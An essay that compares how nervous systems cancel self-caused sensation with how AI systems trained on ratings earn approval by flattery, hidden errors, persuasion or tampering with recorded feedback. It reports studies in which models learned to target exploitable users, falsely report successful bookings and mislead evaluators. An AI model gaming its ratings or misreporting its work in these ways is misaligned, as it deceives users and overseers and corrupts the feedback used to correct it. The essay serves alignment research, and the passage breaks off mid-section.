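# Separating self-induced approval from genuine oversight: what reafference can and cannot teach AI training

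## The problem: telling one's own effects from the world's

Shaking a tree branch and resting a hand on a branch moved by the wind produce much the same stimulation in the skin and joints. The German physiologist Erich von Holst used these two cases in 1954 to explain reafference, which is sensory input caused by the animal's own action, and exafference, which is sensory input caused by something else, such as the wind. Animals need to distinguish the two because a gust may call for a response that their own shaking usually does not. *Disentangling Reafferent Effects by Doing Nothing* (Wilkins and Stathis, 2023) took von Holst's example as the starting point for work on artificial agents.

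An AI system that learns from people's ratings is in a comparable position. Some of the approval it gets reflects how well it did the task, but some may come from flattering or misleading the raters, or from influencing the record of their ratings. A high score looks the same either way. Nervous systems have a working method for discounting reafference, which raises the question of how much of that method would carry over to AI training and oversight.

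### Reafference and the forward model

Receptors alone cannot distinguish stimulation caused by the animal from stimulation caused by the world. When the eyes turn, the image sweeps across the retina much as it would if the scene had moved, yet the scene appears to stand still. Fukutomi and Carlson (2020), in *A History of Corollary Discharge*, place the sorting in the central nervous system, which has access to the animal's motor commands, while the receptors do not. Jékely, Godfrey-Smith and Keijzer (2021), in *Reafference and the origin of the self in early nervous system evolution*, apply the terms reafference and exafference to episodes of sensing rather than to types of sense organ. The organ a jellyfish uses to sense tilt may respond to the animal's own swimming at one moment and to a wave at the next.

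Two research groups described the mechanism independently in 1950. In the United States, Roger Sperry, working with fish, introduced the term corollary discharge for any internal signal that derives from a motor command and influences sensory processing. Such a signal may weaken a sensory response, strengthen it, or mark when the animal acted. In Germany, von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt, whose best-known experiment involved flies with rotated heads, proposed the narrower idea of an efference copy, a corollary discharge that the nervous system uses to subtract the self-caused input it expects. Many authors treat the terms as synonyms. In *A primer on corollary discharges*, Whitford and Ford (2026) explain that the broader term has become common because the signals arise at many levels of the motor system and need not be exact copies of a command.

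Subtraction needs a translation step, since a command to the eye muscles is not in a form that anything could subtract from an image. A forward model does the translating. It is a learned predictor of the sensory consequences of an action, and de Graaf, Kloock and colleagues (2026), in *InFoRM*, contrast it with the inverse model, which works in the other direction, from a movement goal to the commands that would achieve it. The motor system sends its command to the muscles and a copy to the forward model. The forward model turns the copy into a prediction of the coming input, and the nervous system compares this prediction with what the senses deliver. What is left over is the residual:

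residual = actual input − predicted self-caused input

If the prediction is accurate, the residual is the exafference. Tickling is the usual example. *Action does not enhance but attenuates predicted touch* defends the account that the brain predicts self-produced touch and weakens it. On this account, people cannot tickle themselves, but others can tickle them because the brain has no matching prediction for another person's touch. This is the leading account, but *Regression to the mean explains perception of action consequences* points to three types of finding that challenge it.

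The residual is only as accurate as the forward model. Wilkins and Stathis observe that an animal always experiences its own effects mixed with the world's, so it is unclear how the forward model learns to predict only the self-caused part. In their example, a two-legged robot learned its forward model on a flat floor and then used the residual to steady itself on slopes. This worked, but the forward model had treated the pull of gravity as an effect of the robot's own steps, so the robot would fail to keep its balance on Mars.

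Jékely and colleagues argue that animals also use reafference as a source of information. Some electric fish depend on it, finding objects by the distortions in their own electric pulses.

### How approval trains an AI system

Approval is a judge's rating of an action or answer, used as a training signal. The judge is the person or model whose ratings train or oversee the system. Developers rely on approval because some goals are hard to specify formally. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) gives the example of helpfulness, which people can still rate in a particular answer. All the leading laboratories use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is built on such ratings.

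Raters first compare answers to the same request and pick the better one. From these choices the developers train a reward model, a second model that gives each answer a score. *Learning to Align, Aligning to Learn* (2025) describes the usual link between scores and choices, a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that a rater prefers A is

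P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores mean that a rater is equally likely to choose either answer, and a two-point lead for A means that a rater would choose A about 88 times in 100. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the raters' actual choices. The system then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the system's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. In a common variant, another AI model replaces or supplements the human raters and judges the answers against a written set of principles.

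Two of the assumptions behind all this, according to *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), are that raters recognize good work and that the reward model represents their preferences faithfully. The second assumption often fails. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), current methods tend to learn correlates of human feedback and miss its causes. Suppose raters favor confident answers because confident answers are usually right. The reward model may then give high scores to confidence itself, and optimization will produce confident answers whether or not they are right.

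Standard reinforcement learning algorithms also assume that the learner cannot tamper with its reward, as Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) point out in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. A system that converses with its judges does not obviously meet that condition, and one that can run commands on the computers that store their ratings is even less likely to.

### Earned and induced approval

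A car repair can illustrate the remaining terms. A driver is sure her battery has failed. The mechanic can see that the alternator is at fault, but he agrees with her, compliments her ear for engines and sells her a battery. This is sycophancy, which means endorsing or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. Anthropic's *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models* (2023) reported it in five leading AI assistants of the time, across four kinds of writing task.

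Now suppose that the driver leaves two stars on a feedback card and the mechanic changes them to five. This is feedback tampering: changing the feedback signal, or the process that produces it, instead of earning the feedback. In *REALab*, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) count human supervisors among the processes that an agent can corrupt, so the line between feedback tampering and sycophancy is not sharp. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) uses the older word wireheading for tampering with the channel through which the system observes its reward. It treats wireheading as a special case of reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in a reward, but with a different remedy. A badly specified reward needs a better specification, but if the system can overwrite its reward, rewording the objective won't fix the problem, and the reward has to be put outside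 the system's control.

Self-induced approval is the part of a rating that the system gained by influencing the judge or the feedback channel rather than by doing the task well. If the repair was worth two stars to the driver and the card shows five, three stars are self-induced, whether the mechanic flattered her or altered the card. Genuine oversight is feedback that tracks how good the action was by the judge's informed and unmanipulated standards. The driver comes close to giving it if a second mechanic, with nothing to sell, looks under the hood and tells her what the first one did before she fills in the card.

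That definition requires the judge to be informed because even a sincere judge can rate something that did not happen. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) therefore propose modeling what the evaluator believes the system did before drawing conclusions from the rating. The timing of feedback also matters. *RLHS* (2025), named after a training method that uses simulated hindsight, found that feedback given at the end of a consultation with an AI system often misrepresented how well the exchange had served the user.

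### The correspondence, and its weak row

Set side by side, the two problems line up roughly as follows.

| In the animal | In a system trained on approval | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Motor command | Output: an answer or an action | Well. Both exist before any feedback arrives, and both can be copied. |
| Sensation | The judge's rating | Fairly well, though a judge with beliefs and moods stands between output and rating. |
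| Forward model | A predictor of the approval an output will get | Well in form. A reward model already predicts preferences from answers. |
| Residual after subtraction | Genuine oversight | Doubtfully. |

The reward model in the third row is a kind of forward model for approval, but training puts it to the opposite use. The nervous system subtracts what its forward model predicts, while RLHF optimizes for the answers with the highest predicted approval.

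The comparison may fail in the last row. The wind blows whether or not anyone shakes the branch, so subtracting everything the hand caused leaves the wind untouched. But a judge's honest rating is a response to the system's answer, so by the plain definition of reafference, the system caused it. If a judge gives a correct proof nine points out of ten and a broken proof two, a good predictor of approval will predict those same scores. Subtracting the prediction then leaves only the judge's mood and other accidents in both cases, and the training signal no longer conveys the difference between the proofs, which was its purpose.

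Only a smaller part of the rating should be subtracted, such as the extra point the judge awards because the proof opens with a compliment. But the compliment and the proof arrive in the same output and raise the same rating. To remove the compliment's effect and keep the proof's, we need to know the causal path by which each affected the rating, and the simple subtraction above doesn't provide that information.

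### Work that comes near

As of December 2026, no substantial work appears to apply reafference explicitly to approval or oversight. The table therefore combines two separate literatures, and none of the researchers cited here proposed it. Even the general idea has had little influence on AI. *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026) reviews five kinds of neural circuit, including those that cancel self-caused sensation, and concludes that none of these insights is currently central to AI development. The closest brain-inspired writing on approval is an online essay, *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, which proposes that the human brain has an "Approval Reward" and connects it with the pride people take in being honest when their role models prize honesty. That hypothesis is about reward rather than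 the brain's discounting of self-caused sensation.

However, several groups have given artificial agents something like a corollary discharge to separate self from world. The closest computational work is by Wilkins and Stathis, whose agents learn to split each observed change into self-caused and external parts by estimating what would have happened under a null action, a designated way of doing nothing. *The Sensation Modulating Network* (2026) describes an agent that behaves as the textbook account predicts. For the same change in a sensor reading, the residual is small when the agent moves through a still world and large when the agent is still and the world moves. Agents may also be able to cope without prediction. *Embodiment Enables Non-Predictive Ways of Coping with Self-Caused Sensory Stimuli* (2022) looked for non-predictive solutions using a simulated robot whose own motors disturbed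 its light sensor.

*From Prediction to Self* (Ye, 2026) proposes a way to measure this distinction. Ye trained a small recurrent network on a four-channel signal, one channel of which the network's own action altered, and compared a predictor that received the action as input with one that did not. The difference in their errors, which he calls agency gain, measures how much knowing the action improves prediction. Compensating for an action was easier than keeping a trace of it. In the 50 steps after the network stopped acting, a probe of its internal state detected the recent action only 12.3 percent of the time, even though the network had been trained to encode it.

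Whether an agent can detect its own effects is a separate question from how it learns from them. Han (2026), in *From Detecting Agency to Doing Work*, rebuilt Ye's comparison in a simple agent and let only significant, self-caused events produce lasting changes in behavior. Agents with and without this rule detected their own effects about equally well (agency gains of 0.828 and 0.825), but only those with it still avoided a harmful action after Han erased their memory of particular episodes. The rule credits self-caused events rather than discounting them, which would be a mistake for approval, because a system that learned only from what it had caused would also learn from successful flattery.

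Two studies examine messages rather than sensations. In one, *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026), communicating agents compare the message they meant to send with its echo. A probe of their internal states detected altered echoes with 91 percent accuracy, and with 87 percent accuracy when the substitute was a message the agent was likely to send. Always guessing the more common case would have been 75 percent accurate. The 87 percent result is more informative because it suggests that the probe detected a mismatch with the intended message, not merely an unusual message.

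In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) apply the comparison with corollary discharge to language models. They placed the same text in a conversation as the model's own message, as the user's, or as a system instruction, and tested 25 models with openly available weights. In 13 of them, the internal representations marked the model's own message as distinct. When asked, seven of those 13 could also identify the message as their own, and no model without the internal mark could. Editing the mark removed this ability, and copying it onto a user's message led models to identify that message as their own.

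This is probably the most relevant result for systems that learn from approval, but unlike a real corollary discharge, the mark follows the role label in the conversation, whether or not the model wrote the text. An efference copy comes from the command itself, whereas anyone who can edit the transcript can change the label. The mark also covers only the message, so a model may represent a compliment as its own without representing its effect on the reader.

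## How nervous systems cancel the input they cause

When a fly's surroundings slide to the right, the fly turns right to follow them. This reflex, the optokinetic response, keeps the image steady on the eyes and helps the fly correct its course after a gust. But a voluntary turn to the left also makes the scene slide to the right, so the reflex should pull the fly back. Since flies turn freely, something must stop the reflex from undoing voluntary turns.

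### Rotated heads and rotated eyes

A 1950 experiment by von Holst and Mittelstaedt suggests that the nervous system does not switch the reflex off during voluntary movement. They rotated a blowfly's head 180 degrees about its long axis, which reversed the direction in which the scene moved across the eyes. As Fukutomi and Carlson recount, the fly began to circle as soon as it moved in either direction, and kept circling. If the reflex had been off, the reversal should not have affected the fly's turns.

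A prediction with a direction, or sign, explains this. Count image motion to the right as positive, and suppose that a left turn normally moves the image at +5. The efference copy predicts +5, and subtracting it leaves nothing for the reflex to act on. In the fly with the rotated head, the same turn moves the image at −5, but the prediction is still +5:

normal head: 5 − 5 = 0

rotated head: −5 − 5 = −10

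The residual is now the signal the fly would get if it stood still and the world slid left at twice the speed. The reflex turns the fly left to follow that motion. Because the fly is already turning left, the reflex reinforces the turn.

A shut-off would remove −5 as easily as +5, so the fly with the rotated head would turn normally. It circles instead, which rules out a shut-off. The circling alone does not prove subtraction, because an uncorrected reflex would also drive this fly in circles. But an uncorrected reflex would stop a normal fly from turning at all, so only a signed correction explains how both flies behave.

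Sperry got the same result in swellfish. He rotated one eye by 180 degrees and covered the other with a foil blinder, and the fish circled. He then removed parts of the nervous system to find which ones the circling depended on. The fish kept circling after he removed their balance organs, forebrain or cerebellum, but stopped when he removed the part of the optic tectum, a visual center in the midbrain, that received input from the rotated eye. Sperry inferred that the visual signal meets the corollary discharge in the tectum. The result fits that explanation, but the fish may have stopped simply because they could no longer process the image.

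Neither experiment recorded a corollary discharge. A moving animal also gets signals from its muscles, joints and balance organs, and its brain could use those to correct for the movement. Some visual neurons in crayfish, for example, stop responding to moving objects while the eye moves, even when an experimenter moves it. There is no motor command in that case, so sensory feedback must be responsible. To isolate the corollary discharge, an experimenter has to block the movement but not the command, which is unusually easy in one family of African fish.

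### One pulse, three treatments

Mormyrids are weakly electric fish. An organ at the base of the tail emits one brief electric pulse for each command from the brain. A drug that paralyzes the muscles also silences this organ, which is a modified muscle. The fish keeps issuing commands, however, and an electrode beside the tail picks them up. The experimenter can then deliver an artificial pulse just after the command, at some unrelated moment, or not at all. Any response in the brain to a command without a pulse must come from the corollary discharge.

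The fish has three electrical senses, each with its own receptors. It detects the pulses of other fish, which is how mormyrids communicate. In active sensing, it finds nearby objects by the distortions they make in its own pulses. In passive sensing, it picks up the weak electric fields that all aquatic animals produce, including the worms and insects it eats. Its own pulse excites all three kinds of receptor, and *Sensory Coding and Corollary Discharge Effects in Mormyrid Electric Fish* (Bell, 1989) describes how the nervous system treats the response of each kind differently.

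In communication, the fish's own pulse is noise that could drown out a neighbor's weak pulse, so the corollary discharge blocks it. The receptors fire a single spike at a short, fixed delay after each pulse, so a complete block of only 1 to 2 milliseconds is enough. The block arrives about a millisecond earlier for signals from the head than for signals from the tail, which have farther to travel. It appears to be hard-wired, since hours of exposure to artificial pulses did not change it. Complete blocks like this work well when the self-caused signal is short and always the same. Crickets have a similar one. A male's song can exceed 100 decibels at the source, and a single identified neuron inhibits his auditory neurons in time with his wingbeats.

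In active sensing, the fish gets information from its own pulse, and other fish's pulses are noise. Here the corollary discharge strengthens the response to input that arrives about 6 to 11 milliseconds after the command. Fukutomi and Carlson trace the block and the enhancement to the same relay nucleus in the midbrain, so one signal has opposite effects in two pathways.

In passive sensing, the pulse is noise again, but blocking the input would leave the fish unable to sense its prey. Each pulse disturbs these receptors for about 100 milliseconds, so at ten pulses a second the block would never lift. *Learning to generalize* (Longtin, 2019) puts the rate during hunting as high as 60 pulses a second. The fish instead subtracts the pulse's effect from the input.

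Whether a self-caused signal is noise therefore depends on the task. None of these neuroscientists discuss approval, but it is closer to active sensing than to passive sensing, because a judge's honest rating, like the distorted field, is a self-caused signal worth keeping. After the enhancement, the active pathway also subtracts, but it removes only the pulse's usual effect and keeps the deviations that objects cause. This works because the pulse hardly varies while the surroundings do. An AI system's answers vary, and their quality and flattery vary with them.

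### Bell's pairing experiment

The evidence that the passive pathway subtracts a learned prediction comes from an experiment Bell reported in 1981. He used paralyzed fish that were still issuing commands and recorded from neurons in the electrosensory lobe, where receptor signals first reach the brain.

At the start, the command alone had no effect on a neuron's firing. Bell then delivered an artificial pulse at a fixed delay after every command. In the neuron Fukutomi and Carlson use as an example, the pulse caused a pause in firing followed by a burst. This response shrank greatly over several minutes of pairing. When Bell turned the pulse off, the command alone produced a response shaped roughly like the original turned upside down. With no more pulses to cancel, this inverted response gradually faded too.

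The inverted response is a negative image, a learned prediction of self-caused input that cancels that input when the two are added. It was hidden during the pairing because it and the pulse's effect added up to almost nothing, and turning off the pulse exposed it. Neither fatigue nor a shut-off would produce a reversed response to a command that previously had no effect on the neuron, although fatigue could explain why the response shrank.

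Studies of the human voice also show that such predictions are specific. People's auditory cortex responds less when they say "ah" than when they hear a recording of it later. Whitford and Ford point out that this reduction disappears if the experimenters distort the sound while the person is speaking. The corollary discharge must therefore carry information about how the voice should sound, as well as signaling that the person is speaking.

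### How synapses build the negative image

The learning takes place where parallel fibers, thin axons that carry the corollary discharge, meet the large neurons of the electrosensory lobe. These synapses follow an anti-Hebbian rule, under which an input grows weaker if it arrives just before the neuron fires a certain kind of spike and can grow stronger otherwise. Many other synapses in the brain follow a Hebbian rule, which instead strengthens an input that tends to arrive just before the receiving neuron fires.

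Suppose that the fish's pulse makes a neuron fire too much 40 milliseconds after the command. The fibers that are active just before that moment become weaker, so the neuron gets less excitation at 40 milliseconds the next time. If the pulse also makes the neuron fire too little at 80 milliseconds, the fibers active around then become stronger and supply the missing excitation. The changes balance out once the neuron fires at its resting rate throughout. In simplified form, the rule for each fiber is

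change in strength = learning rate × (resting rate − firing rate just after the fiber is active)

The neuron needs no separate teaching signal because its own departure from the resting rate serves as the error. But the learning rule works the same way whatever caused the departure, so it counteracts any input that regularly follows the command.

The fibers also have to be active at different times. The command signal is brief, whereas the disturbance lasts for 100 milliseconds or more. If every fiber were active at the same moment, learning could correct the neuron's firing only at that moment. Researchers long assumed that something spread the signal out, and Sawtell and his colleagues eventually found it. Relay neurons called unipolar brush cells delay the signal by varying amounts, so that different fibers carry it at different times. The negative image is the weighted sum of these delayed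 signals:

negative image at time t = w₁g₁(t) + w₂g₂(t) + w₃g₃(t) + …

Here g₁(t) is the activity of the first fiber at time t after the command, and w₁ is the strength of its synapse. With enough different delays, the sum can have almost any shape, including a pause followed by a burst.

This kind of learning drives a neuron's response to the pulse toward zero, yet some of the neurons that learn the prediction also have to pass it on to others. Muller, Abbott and Sawtell, in *A Biophysical Basis for Learning and Transmitting Sensory Predictions*, propose a solution based on modeling and recordings. These neurons produce one kind of spike in their dendrites, where they receive the corollary discharge, and another in their axons, which carry their output. The interaction between the two lets a neuron learn a prediction and still transmit it.

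### Whether cancellation helps the fish

A negative image might still be of little use for detecting prey. The fish's own pulse might saturate the receptors, leaving no prey signal to recover, or the noise in two large signals might hide the small difference between them. In *Internally Generated Predictions Enhance Neural and Behavioral Detection of Sensory Stimuli*, Enikolopov, Abbott and Sawtell (2018) tested whether the negative image helps, using paralyzed fish, artificial pulses and a weak, fluctuating electric field that imitated prey. They scored how well a neuron's firing distinguished periods with this field from periods without it, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

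One receptor fiber scored 0.53, barely better than guessing. Subtracting the average effect of the pulse by computer raised its score to 0.72, so the prey signal was still present in the fiber but masked by the pulse. Two neurons in the electrosensory lobe scored 0.84 and 0.78 before this subtraction, which added only 0.03 to each because the lobe had already removed most of the pulse's effect.

To show that negative images were responsible, Enikolopov and colleagues compared pulses locked to the fish's commands with identical pulses at unrelated times. Detection was better after the locked pulses. They also followed neurons during learning. Detection dropped sharply when the pulses began, then recovered over 10 to 20 minutes, or roughly 2,500 to 5,000 commands, as the response to the pulse faded. When the pulses were not locked to the commands, detection dropped and did not recover.

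The neurons' average response to the prey signal was as large late in the pairing as at the start, so they had not just become less sensitive. The response also varied less from one presentation to the next, as expected if something had subtracted the interference and left the rest of the input unchanged. The fish's behavior changed along with the neurons. A mormyrid briefly speeds up its commands when it detects something new, and this reaction to the artificial prey weakened when the locked pulses began and then returned to normal.

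A final test used AP5, a drug that blocks the weakening of the synapses but not their strengthening. The neurons soon fired a large burst after each command and no longer formed negative images, and both neural and behavioral detection of prey became worse. This shows that the plasticity matters, but not that losing the negative image impaired detection, because the new burst could mask prey by itself. Enikolopov and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test the effect of that loss directly. The comparison of locked and unlocked pulses is the better evidence, since only the timing differed.

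### Balance and the matching of neck signals

The balance organs of the inner ear respond much the same whether a monkey turns its own head or an experimenter turns it. At the next stage, in the vestibular nuclei of the brainstem, certain neurons respond strongly to the imposed movement but only weakly to the monkey's own. These neurons are inhibited only when signals from sensors in the neck match those that the command to the neck muscles should have produced. Fukutomi and Carlson note that experiments did not support the idea that the command inhibits the neurons directly. If a monkey tries to turn its head while a restraint holds it still, the command has no effect on them.

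One experiment revealed this inhibition in much the same way that Bell revealed the negative image. A monkey turned its head while its chair rotated the other way, so its neck moved as commanded but its head moved much less in space. The balance organs therefore sent a weaker signal, and the eight neurons that the researchers could test fired below their resting rates because the cancelling signal was now stronger than the input it had to cancel.

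In *Learning to expect the unexpected*, Brooks, Carriot and Cullen (2015) looked at what happens when the prediction becomes wrong. Monkeys turned their heads back and forth between targets. Then a motor unexpectedly began to resist the movement, cutting its peak speed by about half. The researchers recorded from neurons in the cerebellum and measured their sensitivity, the change in firing (in spikes per second) for each degree per second of head movement.

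| Condition | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Experimenter moves the monkey | 0.35 |
| Monkey moves its own head, no load | 0.10 |
| Load first applied | 0.28 |
| After about 50 movements with the load | 0.09 |
| Load unexpectedly removed for one movement | 0.33 |

With the load on, the neurons at first responded almost as if someone else were moving the monkey. Cancellation then returned within about 50 movements, roughly as fast as the monkey relearned how hard to turn. Removing the load made the new prediction wrong.

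The cancellation seems to lapse when the prediction fails, so the whole movement gets through. Plain subtraction would have given different numbers. Under the load, the head moved more slowly than predicted, so subtraction should have left a residual in the opposite direction. When the load came off, the head moved faster than predicted, and the residual should have been positive. In both cases, the neurons instead responded to the actual movement with nearly their full sensitivity. An animal whose neurons work this way will sometimes treat its own movement as a push, but it is less likely to overlook a real one.

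The source of the prediction is now clearer. *Cerebellar Purkinje cells combine sensory and motor information* (2024) recorded from Purkinje cells, the output neurons of the cerebellar cortex, while two monkeys attempted head movements they could not carry out. A model combining the responses of about 40 of these cells accounted for the cancellation in the vestibular pathway. The interpretation is still debated. *A unified internal model theory to resolve the paradox* explains the data without a special gate. It uses a Kalman filter, a standard method for combining a prediction with noisy measurements, and treats the neurons' responses as the filter's prediction errors.

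The brain can cancel the signal of a self-caused movement in one pathway and still keep it in another for a different purpose. *Ground-truth encoding of self-motion in the primate cerebellar nodulus and uvula* (2026) reports recordings from another part of the cerebellum, which indicate that some Purkinje cells there reliably signal the head's movement even when the monkey causes it.

### A worked example

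A small calculation shows what subtraction removes and what it leaves. Replace the fish's drawn-out response with a single number per pulse. The fish's own pulse always contributes 10, prey contributes 1 when it is present, and the prediction starts at 0. After each pulse, the learner moves its prediction by a tenth of the residual:

new prediction = old prediction + 0.1 × residual

Without prey, the first residual is 10 and the prediction rises to 1. The second residual is 9 and the prediction rises to 1.9. Each pulse leaves nine-tenths of the previous residual, so after n pulses the uncancelled part is 10 × 0.9ⁿ. It is about 1.2 after 20 pulses, still larger than the prey signal, and falls just below 1 after 22.

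When prey is around, the prediction settles near the average input, and the result depends on how often the prey coincides with the pulse.

| Prey present | Prediction settles near | Residual with prey | Residual without prey |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a random tenth of pulses | 10.1 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| On a random half of pulses | 10.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| On every pulse | 11 | 0 | −1, once the prey leaves |

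The learner removes any input that reliably accompanies the command to pulse, regardless of its source. If prey is present on a tenth of pulses, the learner cancels only a tenth of its signal. If prey is present on every pulse, the learner cancels the whole signal, and the fish would notice the prey only when it left.

Real prey is easier to detect than the table suggests. Its electric field fluctuates independently of the fish's pulses, so at any given delay after the command, the field is sometimes positive and sometimes negative. These values average to about zero, so the prediction includes almost none of the prey's signal.

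The learning rate also affects how much of an outside signal the fish cancels. The fading that Enikolopov and colleagues measured suggests a rate nearer to 0.001 than 0.1. Suppose the fish has fully cancelled its own pulse, and a worm then adds 1 to the input on each of the next 50 pulses. At a rate of 0.1, only half a percent of the worm's signal would remain by the end, while at 0.001 about 95 percent would. However, slower learning also means the fish takes longer to adjust when the effect of its own pulse changes.

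### What cancellation depends on

Cancellation needs an accurate copy of the command. In mormyrids, each command produces one pulse and one corollary discharge, and the two stay synchronized. When an experimenter delivers the same pulse without the command, the fish cannot cancel it. The copy must also stay correctly timed as the body changes. Neuroscience News' *Single Brain Hub Coordinates Sensory Predictions Across Changing Bodies* describes a recent map of the circuit in which a single nucleus adjusts the timing of the corollary discharge to changes from hormones, development and evolution. A log of an AI system's outputs could serve as the copy, as long as the system cannot alter the log.

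The mapping from command to input also has to be stable enough to learn. The loaded monkeys lost their cancellation until they had learned the new mapping, and astronauts may go through something similar. *Rapid adaptation of multisensory integration in vestibular pathways* reports that problems with balance and gaze are most serious early in a space flight and again on re-entry. The mapping can still vary, as long as the circuit has information about what is varying. Wallach and Sawtell, in *An Internal Model of Sensorimotor Context in Freely Swimming Electric Fish*, found that fish cancel the effects of their own movements even though those effects depend heavily on what is nearby. Longtin reports that cancellation learned at low pulse rates carries over to the much higher rates used in hunting. A judge's susceptibility to flattery may be harder to track, because it differs from person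 to person and may change once the judge notices the flattery.

Cancellation preserves an outside signal only if the signal is uncorrelated with the command. A worm's electric field is uncorrelated because the worm does not time its movements to the fish's pulses. A judge's honest opinion is correlated with the answer being judged, so a predictor of the whole rating would cancel the opinion too. A predictor with access only to the compliments in an answer could leave the effect of quality intact, but only if good and bad answers were equally flattering.

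Finally, the learner must gain nothing from a wrong prediction. Synapses in the electrosensory lobe change according to spike timing, and a fish with a poor negative image finds less food, so it has no incentive to underestimate its own pulse. In a system trained on approval, the residual would be the reward. If flattery adds two points to a rating and the predictor removes only one, the other point stays in the reward. Training would then favor the kinds of flattery the predictor underestimates. If the system's own behavior helped to train the predictor, training would also favor behavior that kept the estimate low.

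## How AI systems raise their own approval

An AI system can raise its approval in several ways, each affecting a different part of the path from the work to the recorded rating, whereas an electric fish needs to predict the effect of one pulse that hardly varies. The mechanic in the car repair example used two of these ways when he agreed with the driver's wrong diagnosis and changed the stars on her card. He could also have charged her for a new battery and installed a used one, or persuaded her that flickering headlights are normal.

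| Route | What the system puts in | What changes | What the trainer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saying what the judge wants to hear | Agreement, praise or encouragement | The judge's reaction to the answer | A high rating beside a flattering answer |
| Hiding or misreporting facts | A false or incomplete account of the work | The judge's picture of what happened | A high rating and a plausible transcript, unless a separate log shows the failure |
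| Changing the judge | Persuasion or steering, often over several messages | The judge's mood, beliefs or preferences | A sincere high rating, which later ratings may confirm |
| Altering the recorded signal | An action on the files, tests or monitors that carry the feedback | The record, but not the judge's opinion | A score that nobody gave, or no alarm where there should be one |

None of the studies below uses this exact division, and one output can raise approval by two routes at once. For example, a false report that a job succeeded is also what the judge hoped to hear. The division matters because a predictor of self-induced approval would need different information for each route. Flattery is visible in the answer itself, but a false report can look identical to a true one, so the predictor would need an independent log of what the system did. To detect a change in the judge, it would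 need a record of the judge's views from before the conversation. To detect an altered score, it would need a copy of the score that the system could not reach.

### Training on thumbs-up ratings

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users of AI products are an attractive training signal because they are free. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a model learns from such ratings if some users reward the wrong things. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and used language models to play the users.

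Williams and colleagues trained the model with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which needs only a good or bad label for each conversation, whereas standard RLHF needs a choice between two answers. In each round, the model talked with the simulated users, who rated it. KTO then made the highly rated behavior more likely and the poorly rated behavior less likely. They repeated this with the updated model until the ratings stopped rising.

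The study used four environments. In two of them, the model could win approval by agreeing with users. In "therapy-talk", it learned to encourage users who wanted to do something harmful, such as abuse drugs or commit violence, because they gave it good ratings for doing so. In "political-questions", it learned to agree strongly with whatever opinion the user's question implied, however extreme.

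In "Booking-assistance", the user asked for a ticket and the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Mentioning the error tended to bring a bad rating, so the model learned to hide it, either by reporting that the booking had succeeded or by carrying on as if it had not tried yet. Sometimes it cast doubt on the trip instead, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

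In "action-advice", the model could change what the users rating it did and felt. Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience in the simulation, which could raise their ratings for the rest of the conversation. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and users became much more likely to go ahead. Williams and colleagues concede that this setup is unrealistic. None of the environments gave the model access to the stored ratings, so the experiment didn't test whether it would alter them.

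The harmful behavior emerged within a few rounds, even though the model found it only through random variation in its own answers. It also emerged in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

### When only a few users are exploitable

In those tests every user rewarded bad behavior, which is especially implausible for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy-talk users into exploitable users, whose backgrounds suggested they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and others who seemed independent and gave better feedback. When only 2 percent of users were exploitable, the model still learned to encourage harmful behavior in that group while behaving appropriately with everyone else. It could give opposite advice to two nearly identical requests that differed only in the user's character traits. The model learned to target exploitable users even without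 being told they were gullible.

Suppose, for illustration, that 2 percent of users are exploitable and approve only of encouragement, while the rest approve only of honest advice. Giving everyone honest advice would win 98 percent approval, and giving everyone encouragement would win 2 percent. A model that could tell the groups apart and give each what it approves of would win 100 percent. Training for approval would therefore push the model toward targeting exploitable users, but a developer watching the average would see a gain of only two points over honest advice for everyone.

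Standard tests did not reveal the problem either. Scores on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often stayed the same even after training in which every user was exploitable. When 2 percent of users were exploitable, the scores did not differ from the original model's.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up three-quarters of the data, they reduced the harmful behavior only slightly, but they raised the model's benchmark scores, which made the safety improvement look larger than it was.

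The second remedy was to have another model, GPT-4o-mini, filter out conversations it considered harmful before they could serve as good examples. The researchers tried giving it a general instruction, a written set of principles and a five-point harm scale, and also tried using the rejected conversations as bad examples. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best. In booking-assistance, the model stopped falsely telling users that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk them out of booking instead, which the filter often missed. In therapy-talk and political-questions, the filter caught much of the harmful behavior, but the borderline conversations it let through were enough to teach the model to behave harmfully. An imperfect predictor of flattery would have the same problem.

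The experiment's main weakness is that language models played the users, so the 2 percent figure does not estimate how many real people are exploitable. The experiment shows that a small group can be enough if its members reward harmful answers and the conversation contains clues to who they are.

### Convincing people of wrong answers

A model is less able to target paid raters because it usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer, but it can still exploit weaknesses that most people share. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used human evaluators and tasks with known correct answers, which let them compare approval with quality.

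In a reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, most of whom were teachers, writers, editors or college students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In a programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own test cases. The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

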